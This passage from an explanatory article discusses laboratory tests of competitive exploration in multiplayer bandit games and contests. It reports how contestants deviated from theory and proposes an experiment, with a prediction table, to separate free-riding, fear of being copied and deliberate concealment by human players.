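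The contestants departed more clearly from the theory when results were hidden and the winner took everything. The theory predicts that nobody will then try again after a failure, because the rival may already have won. But at a 75% chance of success, contestants were 43 percentage points more likely to try again than in the public winner-takes-all contest, even though a second try was worth only $2.34. They may have overlooked the possibility that the rival had already won. A contestant who did so, and learned only from their own failure, would value a second try at $9.38. This mistake benefits the organiser, who gets extra attempts at the contestants' expense.

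Contestants also tried to duplicate a rival's announced success when the prize was shared, as the theory predicts. All participants saw the four contests in the same order, starting with the one in which successes were hidden and the prize was shared. They could go back and change their answers, but the order may still have affected the results.

### How to test strict rivals

None of these experiments tests Brânzei and Peres's zero-sum game with private results. In the 2025 treasure hunt of Lampert and colleagues, players earned what they found themselves. The competing foragers that Wolfe and Plotkin studied in 2026 were simulated. In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare vary what contestants learn about each other, but only in a winner-takes-all contest. In 2021, Hoelzemann and Klein knew of only one laboratory test of a multiplayer bandit game besides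 their own, by Boyce and colleagues. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the zero-sum game since.

A useful test would need to separate three motives. Players may avoid exploring because a rival would copy them, they may disguise what they have found, or they may free-ride on the rival's exploration. Suppose the risky arm has a uniform prior and the game ends with probability 1% after each round (β = 0.99). The thresholds from the theory then give these predictions:

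| What players earn and see | Safe arm p = 0.53 | Safe arm p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| own total, playing alone | explores | explores |
| own total, sees the rival's choices | at least one explores | at least one explores |
| margin, sees nothing of the rival | both explore | both explore |
| margin, sees the rival's choices | both explore | nobody explores |
| margin, sees choices and results | nobody explores | nobody explores |

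The first two rows test for free-riding, which would show up if players who can watch a rival explore later or less often than players who are alone. The third and fourth rows test the effect of copying. When players cannot see each other, neither can copy or influence the other, so each does best by maximising their own total. If strict rivals explore at p = 0.70 only when neither can watch the other, the fear of being copied explains the difference. The last two rows test whether one round of private knowledge is enough to make exploration worthwhile at p = 0.53.

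Concealment is easier to detect in the three-round game with p = 0.54. The experimenter could make one player explore in round one while the other stays safe, and then let both choose freely. After a failure, the explorer's only reason to pull the risky arm again is to mislead the rival, and after a success, the only reason to leave it is to hide the result. Since people also repeat earlier choices out of habit or optimism, some pairs should play without seeing each other's moves. Any extra bluffing by explorers whose moves are visible to the rival would then be deliberate concealment, and the theory predicts none at this value of p.

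The stakes would have to be high enough for players to notice. In the long game at p = 0.70, a player who explores alone against a copier may end up only about 16 cents behind if a success pays $1. In the experiment by Boyce and colleagues, the $8 players often chose wrongly even when a mistake cost 75 cents. The experimenter could also reduce the role of luck by paying players the expected value of the arms they pulled, as Phillips and colleagues did with their urns.
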